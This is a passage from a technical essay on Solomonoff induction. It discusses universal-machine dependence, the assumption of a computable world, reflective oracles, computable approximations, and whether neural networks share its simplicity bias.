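One half of the proof is easy, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture. For the other half, take any universal prior ξ, however odd, and let c be some average over all universal machines. Since c is semicomputable, ξ already includes it as a hypothesis, with a weight of, say, 2 per cent. Remove half of that weight and rescale what remains. The result, ξ′, is still a universal prior, so it comes from some universal machine, and

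ξ = 0.99 ξ′ + 0.01 c

The right-hand side is an average over all universal machines, with nearly all the weight on one. Even the grue machine's prior is therefore an average of this kind. Young accepts that his method depends on the weights given to the machines, just as Solomonoff's depends on the choice of machine.

The averaging is instead useful for learning from a collection of separate sequences, whereas Solomonoff's method predicts a single sequence. Young's method gives more weight to the machines that predicted earlier sequences well. If the machine that generates the collection starts with a weight of 2^(−20), the method's total excess loss compared with that machine is at most 20 bits, however many sequences there are. Over a thousand sequences, this averages at most 0.02 bits each. Enough data can therefore correct a bad choice of initial weights.

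### Counting only what every machine agrees on

The last remedy is to ignore any prediction that depends on the machine. McQueen and Müller discuss it in a debate about Müller's "algorithmic idealism", which holds that observers' states are more fundamental than the physical world. On this view, the rescaled universal prior gives the objective chance of what an observer will experience next, so the choice of machine cannot be a matter of personal opinion. Müller's solution is to restrict the theory to claims that hold for every universal machine, provided we fix the machine first and do not change it as more data arrive.

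Some claims do pass this test. For example, on every universal machine, the probability of another 1 after n 1s approaches one as n grows. But we can't tell from this how large n has to be. Müller compares this to physics, where calculations often assume that some quantity is small without defining exactly how small, and physicists still know how to use them.

The comparison is not very reassuring, because a physicist can estimate the error from ignoring a small quantity, whereas the error here depends on the machine and has no upper limit over all machines. After any finite record, we can also find one universal machine that favours one digit next and another that favours the other, so no prediction about the next digit passes the test.

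This affects Müller's main application, the problem of Boltzmann brains, which are hypothetical brains that form by chance with false memories and usually disintegrate at once. He argues that an observer with ordinary memories should expect ordinary experiences next, because they make the whole record more compressible. McQueen questions what the probabilities refer to and how much an observer's state reveals about its surroundings. The argument also concerns a finite record, so some universal machine reverses its conclusion. Müller can exclude that machine by requiring us to fix a reasonable one in advance, but then he needs a standard for what counts as reasonable.

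## Whether the world must be computable

Changing the universal machine changes the weights of Solomonoff's hypotheses but not the hypotheses themselves, because every universal machine can run the same programs. Whichever machine we choose, the convergence theorem assumes that the data come from a computable measure. A measure is computable if some program can calculate the probability of any finite sequence to any desired precision. The forecaster doesn't need to know the program.

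The data themselves can be uncomputable. A fair coin's measure is computable, because a program only has to calculate 2^(−t), the probability of any particular sequence of t flips. But only countably many infinite sequences are computable, and the coin produces each with probability zero, so it almost surely produces a sequence that no program can print. The theorem still applies, because the assumption fails only if no program can calculate the probabilities.

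### The physical Church-Turing thesis

Hutter defends the assumption by appealing to the Church-Turing thesis. Copeland (2017), in *Physical Uncomputability*, argues that the original thesis, which is about calculations a person could carry out, does not imply that the physical world is computable. He considers that question open.

Copeland and Shagrir distinguish three claims about physics in *Physical Computability Theses*. The modest claim is that no physical computing device can compute more than a Turing machine can. The bold claim extends this to the behaviour of every physical system, whether or not anyone could use it as a computer. The super-bold claim adds that a program could answer every question about a system's behaviour, including whether it is stable in the long run. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory would violate the super-bold claim. We can work out its state after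 any number of steps, but no program can determine whether it will ever stop for everything it might run.

Solomonoff's theorem needs something close to the bold claim, at least for whatever produces the data. It doesn't need the super-bold claim, because the predictor only has to give probabilities for one digit at a time. In *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, Piccinini (2011) defends the modest claim by counting only processes that a finite observer could use to obtain the values of a function, and argues that nobody has shown that the proposed counterexamples can be used this way. The modest claim is too weak for the theorem, because a process that nobody can use as a computer could still produce uncomputable data.

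The best evidence for the bold claim is that physicists can simulate the systems their theories describe. The computer pioneer Konrad Zuse went further and proposed that the physical universe is itself a computer. Robin Gandy argued that any discrete, deterministic machine is computable if its parts have a minimum size and its signals have a maximum speed. But Roger Penrose thinks that human thought depends on uncomputable physics. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak examine all three ideas in *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*.

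The success of simulations is weaker evidence that the world is computable than it looks. Scientists can test a theory only if they can calculate its predictions, so the theories that have passed their tests would probably be computable even if the world were not. Computability describes what people and machines can work out by following rules, and it is unclear why that limit should apply to nature. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

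Known physics may also contain counterexamples. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found computable starting conditions for the wave equation that lead to an uncomputable solution. But those conditions are not fully smooth, and someone would have to set them up with infinite precision. Another proposal uses a rotating black hole. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, an observer who falls in can receive, within a finite time on her own clock, every signal that a computer outside sends over an infinite future. If the computer signals only when its program stops, the observer can learn whether the program ever stops. But the computer would have to run forever, and nobody knows whether real black holes permit this.

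### What could count as evidence

No finite record of data can refute the assumption that the world is computable, because for every such record there is a program that prints it. A record can't confirm the assumption without a theory either, because every record is also the beginning of uncountably many uncomputable sequences.

Evidence that the world is uncomputable would have to come through a physical theory. Suppose physicists found a box with a lamp, and their best theory implied that the lamp lights up for exactly those programs that eventually stop. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it stops. If the lamp stayed dark for a program that later stopped, the theory would be wrong. But a computable imitation that ran each program for a trillion steps, and lit the lamp only if the program had stopped by then, would match the box in every test that ran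 no longer than that. Physicists might still come to believe the theory if it explained many other things as well. No evidence could raise the theory's weight in Solomonoff's predictor, which gives every uncomputable source a weight of zero. Sterkenburg calls the claim that nature is computable "hard to evaluate", which seems right, since the data alone cannot settle it.

### When the assumption fails

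The universal prior can predict well even when it gives the true source a weight of zero. Suppose the data are the correct answers for the box, so that digit n is 1 if program number n eventually stops and 0 otherwise. No program prints the whole sequence, but a short one can print the first million digits if it contains the number of 1s among them. It runs the first million programs side by side until that many have stopped, then prints 1 for those and 0 for the rest, which will never stop. In the simple code for whole numbers, the number of digits and the number of 1s take at most 39 bits each. By the halving argument, the prior therefore gives the correct digit a probability of one half or less in at most 78 of the first million rounds, plus a constant for the rest of the program. For the first billion rounds, the limit is 118 plus the same constant. The prior can do this only because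 it is itself uncomputable, so no real forecaster could match it.

With other uncomputable sources, the predictions never converge to the true probabilities. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once for every future round and keeps the results in a secret list. In each round, they use the list to choose between a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that does so 10 per cent of the time, then toss the chosen coin. Almost surely, no program can reproduce the list, so the true probabilities given the list are uncomputable. Someone who predicts using the list has an average log loss of about 0.47 bits per toss. To everyone else, the results look exactly like tosses of a fair coin, so Solomonoff's predictions converge to one half, which differs from the true probability by 0.4 in every round.

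But if we count generating the list as part of the random process, the source is a fair coin. The assumption then holds, and the predictions converge to the true probabilities. So whether the source is computable can depend on how much of it we treat as random. In either case, no computable predictor could do noticeably better on these data.

### Finding patterns in part of the data

Often only part of the data follows a pattern. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) consider sequences in which every second digit copies the one before it, while the other digits can be anything. The copied digits are easy to learn to predict, but if the other digits have no computable source, neither does the whole sequence, so the 1978 theorem does not apply. The same problem arises in classification. A fairly simple rule may determine the correct label for a picture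 of a handwritten letter, even if no computable process determines which pictures arrive.

Lattimore and colleagues proved that Solomonoff's rescaled predictor can learn such patterns. Suppose a computable rule takes the digits so far as input and either predicts the next one or makes no prediction. If it makes infinitely many predictions and all of them are correct, the probabilities that Solomonoff's predictor assigns to the predicted digits converge to one, however unstructured the rest of the sequence is.

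The proof deals with programs that print the data so far and then get one of these digits wrong. If we cut off such a program's output at its first disagreement with the rule, the program describes a finite string and marks where that string ends. Steffen Lempp and three colleagues had shown that along any infinite sequence, the combined weight of descriptions that mark an end becomes negligible compared with the universal prior. The wrong digits therefore end up with almost no probability.

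Without the rescaling, the probabilities of the copied digits can fail to converge to one, because some weight belongs to programs that stop printing. Lattimore and colleagues show this by choosing a threshold such as 2^(−100) and approximating the prior from below. Whenever the prior of one continuation rises above the threshold, they append the other digit. Each step discards more than 2^(−100) of the prior, so the process must end, and neither continuation then has a prior above the threshold. But a short program that contains the number 100 can carry out this procedure, so the string it produces has a much larger prior, at least 2^(−13) times a constant. The predicted probabilities of 0 and 1 after this string therefore add up to almost zero. Lattimore and colleagues then join such strings together, using ever smaller thresholds, and write each digit twice. On the resulting sequence,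 the predicted probabilities of the copied digits do not converge to one.

This failure is less serious than it sounds. Rescaling does not change the ratio between the two probabilities, so even the original predictor eventually assigns the copied digit a far higher probability than its opposite. Lattimore and colleagues also show that the copied digit's probability never falls below some positive constant.

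The positive result covers many cases in which the world as a whole is uncomputable, but it sets no bound on the number of errors and requires a rule that is always right. It does not apply, for instance, if the labels are wrong 5 per cent of the time. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) still describes the extension to random patterns as an open problem.

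Dominance alone cannot explain the result, because the original prior also has dominance but its probabilities can fail to converge. But Lattimore and colleagues' theorems hold for every universal machine, including one that gives "one hundred 1s, then 0s" more weight than "always 1", so the theorems do not support favouring the shorter of two particular rules either.

### Worlds that contain the predictor

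A source can also be uncomputable because it reacts to the predictions. In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) give the example of an environment that always produces the digit the predictor considers less likely, and point out that one could do this to a real predictor. Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable, so this environment is too, and it is not among the hypotheses.

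We can still work out what happens from the regret bound. As in Putnam's construction, the predictor loses at least one bit on every digit. But its hypotheses include the fair coin, which loses exactly one bit per digit, so the predictor's total loss can exceed the number of digits by at most a constant. Its predictions must therefore approach one half, which means it treats the opponent as a series of coin tosses even though the opponent's strategy is perfectly regular.

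The difficulty is more general than this example. Solomonoff's method needs more computing power than its hypotheses have in order to work out what they predict, so the hypotheses cannot include the method itself or any equally powerful method. But real forecasters and investors live among many others who are as capable as they are.

Game theorists know a version of this as the grain of truth problem. A Bayesian player can learn to predict an opponent who uses one of the strategies the player considers possible. If the opponent is also a Bayesian, the class of strategies that the players consider possible must include their own best replies, given their beliefs. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. One suitable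 class consists of strategies that cooperate until a set round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. If we add "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may no longer belong to the class.

Their solution uses a reflective oracle. We can ask such an oracle whether a given machine will print 1 with probability above p, even if that machine can consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability of printing 1 is above p, and no if the probability of printing 0 is above 1 − p. In the remaining cases, such as when the probability of printing 1 is exactly p, it may answer at random.

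This freedom avoids the usual contradiction. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether the machine itself is more likely than not to print 1, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the machine prints 1 with probability 1 − q. When q is below one half, the machine is more likely than not to print 1, so the oracle should always have answered yes. The same reasoning rules out any q above one half, since the oracle should then always have answered no. The only consistent value of q is therefore one half, which means the machine prints 1 half the time.

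Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Their procedure lists all questions and tries approximate answers to the first few, running each machine for a limited number of steps to check for inconsistencies. It then adds another question and increases the precision, changing earlier answers whenever it reaches a dead end. There are finitely many options at each stage, so every answer eventually settles.

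Machines with a reflective oracle form a class that contains its own Bayesian mixture. According to Fallenstein and colleagues, their reflective version of Solomonoff induction converges on every environment that such machines can compute, including the one that reverses its predictions. In that environment, each digit has a probability of one half. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015) adds that agents with access to the oracle play a Nash equilibrium when they meet, meaning that none could do better by changing strategy alone.

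For agents that have to learn which game they are playing, belonging to the right class is not enough to ensure that they approach an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesians who repeatedly play matching pennies, where one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. With certain dogmatic priors, the first repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the rounds and could win them all, but never tries anything else. Agents who act on a hypothesis drawn at random from their current beliefs, a method called Thompson sampling, explore enough to approach an equilibrium. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) concluded that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to the original problem, in which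 Bayesian players know the game. They supplied a solution.

Reflective oracles solve a problem with Solomonoff's class of hypotheses, but only in theory. All the machines must share one oracle, and Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the real world contains no reflective oracles. Wyeth and Hutter regard the approach as excellent and perhaps underappreciated because at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that AIXI, the ideal agent based on Solomonoff's method, is not limit computable, although a version that settles for slightly less reward is. Wyeth and Hutter consider it a serious limitation that agents with reflective oracles still have unlimited computing power.

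### Machines with stronger oracles

A reflective oracle doesn't help against sources more powerful than the predictor. A halting oracle, which can tell whether any ordinary program will stop, could calculate a limit-computable reflective oracle's answers to any precision. A machine with a halting oracle could therefore act as a source outside the reflective class and keep printing digits to which the reflective predictor assigns a probability of about one half or less.

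We could instead give all of Solomonoff's hypotheses a halting oracle from the start. The convergence proof still works, since it needs only a countable class, and it now covers every source that a machine with this oracle can compute. When the task is to predict which programs halt, the new mixture's total surprise has a fixed limit, whereas the original prior's limit keeps growing. The new mixture also never does much worse than the original prior, which is one of its hypotheses. If that hypothesis has a weight of 2^(−10), the new mixture's total surprise is at most ten bits higher.

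However, Putnam's construction works at every level, so a machine with a stronger oracle can defeat the new mixture too. It can also defeat the higher-level universal measures that Jürgen Schmidhuber defined in 2002, which are computable only in the limit.

Computability is therefore one of many possible stopping points. The best reason to stop there is that forecasters can only use prediction methods that a program can carry out, but this doesn't show that the source of the data is computable. If someone built a device that could answer questions no program can, we could attach it to the universal machine and repeat the construction with the stronger machine.

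### Is computability a kind of simplicity?

Every computable measure has a finite description, whereas almost all measures have none. One could therefore argue that assuming a computable source already assumes a simple world. But a finite description can be any length, and some uncomputable sequences are easy to describe.

| Sequence | Can a program print all of it? | Bits needed for the first million digits |
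|---|---|---|
| Endless 1s | Yes | A small constant |
| A million recorded coin tosses, then endless 0s | Yes | Almost certainly about a million |
| Which programs eventually stop | No | At most 78, plus a constant |

The assumption allows the second sequence, which is extremely complicated for as long as most people would watch it. It excludes the third as a deterministic source, even though the first million digits are highly compressible. Whether a sequence is computable therefore doesn't determine how simple its observed part is.

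For deterministic sources, the assumption implies a kind of simplicity in the long run. A program of fixed length prints the whole sequence, so the number of bits needed per digit falls towards zero. But this may take longer than the age of the universe, and sequences from random sources may never become compressible. A fair coin is a computable source, yet a typical sequence of its tosses needs about one bit per digit however long it gets.

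Sterkenburg calls the assumption of a semicomputable source one of "effectiveness" rather than simplicity, which seems the better description.

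## Whether computable approximations keep the guarantees

No computer can run Solomonoff's method exactly, even if a computable process generates the data. In the abstract of a 2009 paper, included in his *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff wrote that the method's incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". We can get closer to the exact method by using more computing time.

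### Limiting length and time

The usual way to get closer is to limit what the programs may do. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, consider only programs of at most L bits, stop each one after s steps, and cut off its output after n symbols:

M_{s,L,n}(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over minimal programs p for x that stay within the limits

A computer can work out this sum because it is finite, and it rises towards M(x) as the limits grow.

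On the machine from the worked example, if programs are limited to seven bits, only the program for endless ones remains after ten 1s, so the forecaster gives another 1 a probability of 100 per cent. A limit of eight bits adds the programs that switch or stop, and the probability falls to 94 per cent, almost exactly the value without a limit. But if the true rule is "ten ones, then zeros", the forecaster limited to seven bits gives the eleventh digit a probability of zero. Its loss is then infinite, whereas the exact prior's total loss on that sequence is never more than eight bits.

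A forecaster can avoid some of these failures by raising the limits as the data accumulate. Suppose a program of k bits prints the true sequence fast enough to stay within the limits in every round. The limited prior then always gives the true sequence so far a probability of at least 2^(−k). The wrong continuations in different rounds exclude one another, so their prior probabilities add up to at most one and must shrink towards zero. Since the probability of the true sequence stays above a fixed bound, the predictions converge. This forecaster therefore keeps the convergence guarantee for deterministic sources that run within the limits, but loses it for slower ones. One example, from Putnam's diagonal argument, is a computable sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the one the forecaster expects. No program can print this sequence within the limits, because the forecaster would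 then learn to predict it.

### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that losing universal convergence undermines the usual defence of Solomonoff induction. When critics object that its predictions depend on the choice of universal Turing machine (UTM), defenders reply that different universal priors converge as data accumulate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, for example, states that the method succeeds asymptotically "even for terrible choices of the UTM". When critics object that the prior is uncomputable, defenders reply that we can approximate it. Neth points out that these replies conflict, because only the exact priors are sure to converge, and two computable approximations may not.

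We can reconstruct the argument with a simple case. Ana and Ben use different machines, and each considers only hypotheses with codes of at most 20 bits. The rule "always 1" has a 10-bit code on Ana's machine and a 30-bit code on Ben's. Suppose the only other hypothesis within the limit on both machines is a fair coin. Ana gives "always 1" a weight of 1/1024 and the coin the rest, while Ben gives the coin all the weight. The source then produces only 1s.

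| 1s seen so far | Ana's probability of another 1 | Ben's probability of another 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.05% | 50% |
| 10 | 75% | 50% |
| 20 | 99.95% | 50% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50% |

Ana and Ben nearly agree at first, but seeing the same evidence makes them disagree more. If they had used the exact priors of the same two machines, both would have converged on the right answer, because Ben's prior would have given "always 1" a small positive weight.

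Ben can fix this problem by raising his limit to 30 bits, but no limit, or rule for raising the limit, fixes it in general. Putnam showed that every computable predictor fails to learn some computable sequence. A second forecaster can mix the first forecaster's predictor with the rule for the sequence it fails to learn. The mixture is also computable, and it does learn the sequence, so the two forecasters will disagree about that sequence forever.

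Defenders therefore have to choose between computable approximations and universal convergence. With approximations, the choice of machine can affect predictions permanently. Universal convergence requires a method that is essentially uncomputable, so two people with different machines would know only that idealised versions of themselves would come to agree.

Approximations still converge on any deterministic source that runs within both forecasters' time limits, and that may be enough for many purposes. But this guarantee assumes that the source is computable within a certain time, which is a stronger assumption than that it is computable.

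### Guidance from an unreachable ideal

Sterkenburg raises the more basic problem that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to some universal prior. For example, a machine could run Laplace's rule if its input begins with a 1, run an ordinary universal machine if its input begins with a thousand 0s, and otherwise print nothing. This machine is universal, but if we keep only hypotheses with codes shorter than a thousand bits, Laplace's rule is the only one left, so it is an early approximation to the machine's prior. The same construction would work with a rule that predicts a 0 after every run of ten 1s.

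Sterkenburg uses this point against the idea that machine learning is progressing towards Solomonoff's ideal, since that description would fit any methods researchers used. The point also implies that the advice to approximate a universal prior excludes nothing until someone has chosen a machine. Sterkenburg calls the advice "exceedingly weak" and thinks it amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. Defenders would add that we should weight the hypotheses by simplicity, but he replies that every predictor favours short descriptions in some language.

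But an ideal can guide people who will never reach it. Sterkenburg compares the gold standard to ideal epistemology, the study of standards of rationality that no real person could meet. The philosopher Jennifer Carr has defended this kind of study. Nobody can check all of their beliefs for consistency, but someone who notices a contradiction has a reason to revise a belief. Similarly, a forecaster who finds a short program that fits the data has a reason to take it into account, even though nobody can find all such programs. And if we choose the machine in advance, a larger budget brings the limited prior closer to the exact one.

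A closer approximation to the ideal does not always predict better, which weakens the claim that a forecaster can benefit from the ideal without being near it. As we saw with the invented machine, finding one more program can move a prediction further from its exact value. The regret bound for finite pools also gives a reason to add promising programs, without relying on an uncomputable ideal.

### Training on random programs

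Grau-Moya, Hutter and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to approximate Solomonoff induction with neural networks. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions and ran each for up to 1,000 steps. They then trained the networks to predict each symbol of the output from the symbols before it, adjusting them to lower their average log loss.

Average loss is lowest when a predictor's probabilities match how often each sequence occurs in the training data. Here random programs produce the data, so the best predictor is the limited prior, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one. A perfectly trained network would therefore make the same predictions as a Bayesian who had considered every program within the limits. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume a network can represent this predictor and that training will find it.

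They changed the sampling so that it no longer depended on program length alone, which gave them 137 times as many interesting programs. They proved, as Sterkenburg had, that such changes still yield a universal prior.

To see how close the networks came to an ideal predictor, Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained some on a simpler family of random sources, for which a computer can calculate the best predictions. The largest Transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, matched those predictions. The best predictions can't be calculated for the random programs, so they compared each network's loss with an upper limit based on the probability of the program that had printed the sequence. All the networks had losses below this limit, which they describe as rather loose, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. Transformers trained only on random programs also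 became slightly more accurate on a separate set of 15 tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

The networks were trained on sequences of 256 symbols, and the Transformers did not generalise to sequences of 1,024. This matters because Solomonoff's theorem concerns what happens as the data grow without limit. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks mimic the universality of Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) adds that a low prediction loss does not by itself show that a network weights programs by 2^(−|p|). Young regards his hierarchical method as the ideal version of this kind of training, but concedes that it is as incomputable as Solomonoff's.

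### When training is slightly imperfect

Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, left open what happens when training falls short of the best predictor. Li and Teng took up this question in a preprint of October 2026. They assume that on sequences drawn from the ideal mixture, the trained predictor's expected total log loss exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits. For a source with weight w, they then prove that the trained predictor's expected total squared error is at most about

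1.1 × (log(1/w) + η/w)

The first term resembles Solomonoff's limit, but the second grows much faster as the weight falls. The table shows the limits when η is only 0.01 bits. Li and Teng add up the errors for both digits, so their totals are twice those in the 1978 theorem.

| Weight of the source | Limit for the exact mixture | Limit for the trained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−10) | 6.9 | 22 |
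| 2^(−20) | 13.9 | 11,500 |
| 2^(−30) | 20.8 | 11.8 million |

The second term is so large because a source with a weight of one in a billion supplies only about a billionth of the training data, so mistakes on it barely affect the average loss. Suppose a rule fixes every digit, and the mixture gives its opening digits a probability of 2^(−30). We could change the predictor to give 1 a probability of one half for each of the 10.7 million digits after this opening. This would raise the average loss by at most 0.01 bits. But if the rule is the true source, each changed prediction adds one half to the total squared error, for a total of about 5.4 million. Li and Teng prove that errors of this order are possible for infinitely many computable sources, so no proof could lower the limit by more than a constant factor.

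The guarantee is far better on average. If we draw the sources with the same probabilities as in training, the expected extra error is at most 0.7η, or 0.007 in this example. This is because the network's average extra error depends only on how far its prediction is from the mixture's, however wrong it is about a particular rare source. Suppose two equally likely hypotheses give a 1 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The mixture predicts 0.7, and its average squared error is 0.04. A network that predicts 0.6 has an average squared error of 0.05. The difference, 0.01, is the squared distance between 0.6 and 0.7.

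No real network can satisfy this assumption on unlimited data, however large η is. A predictor that stayed within η bits of the universal mixture forever would have finite total squared error for every computable source, so it would learn every computable sequence. By Putnam's argument, no computable predictor can do that. The average result also holds for sequences of a fixed length, and this version can apply to real networks.

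Li and Teng also consider networks trained on a limited number of sequences. The part of the average error that comes from having too little data shrinks exponentially as the number of sequences grows, but the rate depends on the sequences' length. The test sequences also have to be as long as the training ones. Performance on longer sequences, where the Transformers failed, remains an open problem. Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft all their proofs, then checked and revised them.

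The prior matters more in these bounds than in those for the exact mixture. Halving a source's weight raises the exact mixture's limit on total surprise by one bit, but for an imperfect predictor it also doubles the term η/w. Giving short programs more weight therefore protects them much better against errors in training. But, as with the earlier bounds, long programs would get the same protection if they had the larger weights.

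### The cost of changing machines

The average result assumes that the test sources have the same probabilities as the training sources. Li and Teng extend it to cases in which no source is more than C times as probable in the test as in training. The expected extra error, compared with the ideal mixture for the test, is then at most

0.7 × (√(log C) + √(Cη))²

We can apply this to training on one universal machine's prior and testing on another's. If c is the constant from the invariance theorem, a source's unscaled weight differs between the machines by a factor of at most 2^c. Rescaling the weights to add up to one can contribute another factor of 2^c, so C is at most 4^c.

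For an exact predictor, η is zero and the limit grows only in proportion to c. For an imperfect one, 4^c multiplies the training error. If c is 10 bits, the limit is about 14 for an exact predictor, but about 7,900 for a predictor with an η of 0.01. If c is 50 bits, η would have to be about 10^(−30) to keep Cη near one. Actual errors may be much smaller than these upper limits, but the limits show that a constant considered harmless in the exact theory can matter a great deal for a trained network.

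Li and Teng suggest giving important tasks a larger share of the training data. If a family of tasks makes up a fraction λ of the data, the upper bound on its average extra error is of the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare those tasks are under the universal prior. With a tenth of the data and an η of 0.01, the second term is only 0.1. Someone then has to decide before training which tasks matter. This is close to Sterkenburg's advice to think hard about a method's inductive assumptions instead of trying to approximate a universal method.

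## Whether trained neural networks have a Solomonoff-like simplicity bias

Most neural networks learn from text, images and other human data rather than the output of random programs, so they are not designed to imitate Solomonoff's method. Ebtekar and colleagues nevertheless suggest, on evidence they call preliminary, that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate it. They note that the leading kinds of network increasingly support general, even universal, forms of computation. But a network that can run many programs need not favour the short ones. Even if it does, Solomonoff's theorems may not explain why it predicts well.

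### Too many functions fit the data

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and modern networks often have far more weights than training examples. Statisticians would traditionally expect such a network to memorise its examples and do badly on new ones. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks on pictures with random labels. The labels had no relation to the pictures, yet the networks fitted them almost perfectly. When trained with the correct labels, the same networks fitted the training pictures and also labelled new ones well.

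*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why the usual theorems about simple classes of hypotheses do not account for this. Those theorems guarantee that a hypothesis from a simple class has a similar error on the training examples and on new ones. But the networks fitted random labels, which they could not have done if training could reach only a simple class of functions. Zhang's group also switched off the usual techniques for penalising complexity, and the networks did only slightly worse on new pictures.

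If a random tenth of all labels are wrong, a network that fits every training label has zero training error but will disagree with at least a tenth of new labels. No theorem could then guarantee that its training error is close to its error on new data, however many training examples there are.

Something else must explain why training finds a function that works on new data, when so many others fit the training data equally well. A popular answer is that networks have a built-in bias toward simple functions.

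### Functions from random weights

Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured this preference in a system small enough to analyse in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), which *Nature Communications* published in 2025 with the title reworded as a statement. The networks computed functions that take seven binary digits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so we can write each function as a string of 128 binary digits, and there are 2^128 functions, about 3 × 10^38.

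The researchers set the weights of a ten-layer network at random a hundred million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The share of random settings that yield a function serves as its prior probability, P(f), before any training. They estimated each function's complexity, K(f), with a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by pointing back to patterns that have already appeared in it. The highest probabilities fell exponentially as complexity rose:

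P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the system. Other measures of complexity gave similar results.

How fast probability falls with complexity matters because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. There are about 2^50 times as many functions of complexity 100 as of complexity 50. If each complex function is 2^50 times less probable than each simple one, the two groups have the same total probability. If each is only 2^40 times less probable, the complex group is about a thousand times as probable as the simple group, even though each simple function is still more probable than each complex one.

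In networks with a certain S-shaped activation function, drawing the random weights from a wider range makes complex functions more common. Mingard and colleagues used this to weaken the simplicity bias without removing it. With the widest range, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. With the narrowest, every level of complexity had roughly the same total probability.

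They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 labels and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the remaining labels. When the target function was simple, the strongly biased networks made far fewer errors than the weakly biased ones. When the target was very complex, both did badly. In a related test with 100 training labels and 10,000 samples, the strongly biased networks never learned a function with complexity much above 70, and the weakly biased ones never learned one with complexity much below 70.

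The researchers tested whether the functions that random weights produce are informative about trained networks. They used Bayes' rule to predict the outcome of training, multiplying the prior probability of each level of complexity by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit the training labels. For example, a function that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs fits 64 random examples with a probability of about one in 850. The predictions closely matched the results of gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

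The pattern also appeared in networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 small photographs. A wider spread of initial weights made complex functions more common and predictions worse. For the handwritten digits, the advantage of networks more strongly biased toward simple functions shrank when the researchers replaced a quarter or half of the labels with wrong ones.

This is good evidence that a bias towards simple functions helps these networks to learn simple targets. It is weaker evidence that simplicity itself is responsible, because the wider weights that reduce this bias also make a network less smooth, so its output changes more abruptly when its input changes slightly. Mingard and colleagues were also unable to make the bias much stronger than normal. They suggest a link to Solomonoff induction, but say that much more work is needed to find out whether it is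 "superficial or profound".

### Simple functions with low probability

The formula above sets only an upper limit on a function's probability, so complex functions are improbable, but simple ones can be too. In *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022) found many simple but improbable patterns in four systems that turn random inputs into patterns: a very limited kind of computer, economic time series, RNA folding, and polynomial curves. None of these is a neural network, but they report that almost all known examples of simplicity bias, including those in machine learning, also produce simple but improbable patterns.

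In the economic data, each digit recorded whether a value was above or below the series' average. A run of 0s followed by a run of 1s was about a thousand times as common as a run of 1s with a single 0 in the middle, although the two had the same estimated complexity. Any steadily growing quantity produces the first pattern, while the second requires one very low value among high ones, which rarely happens.

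Alaskandarani and Dingle also tested how well complexity predicts which of two patterns is more probable. For the limited computer, the simpler pattern was the more probable one 79 per cent of the time when random inputs had generated both patterns, but only 63 per cent of the time when they drew both from the list of possible outputs with every output equally likely. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

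The universal prior cannot give a simple pattern a very low probability. It gives a sequence x a probability of at least 2^(−K(x)), which is the contribution of the shortest program for x. A simple pattern that the limited computer almost never produces still has a short program on a universal machine.

Solomonoff's guarantee for simple sources depends on the lower limit, and an upper limit gives no such guarantee. A network could avoid complex functions and still need very many examples to learn some simple ones.

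### Small weights and short programs

Three papers from 2026 relate networks more directly to algorithmic theories of simplicity. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) proposes an explanation, based on program length, of why networks usually predict better when trained with weight decay, a common technique that shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step.

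His theorem concerns the smallest weights with which a network can compute a given function f. If we raise the size of every weight to some fixed power p of at least 1 and add up the results, the smallest possible total, N(f), satisfies

N(f)/δ^p ~ K(f)/log₂ K(f)

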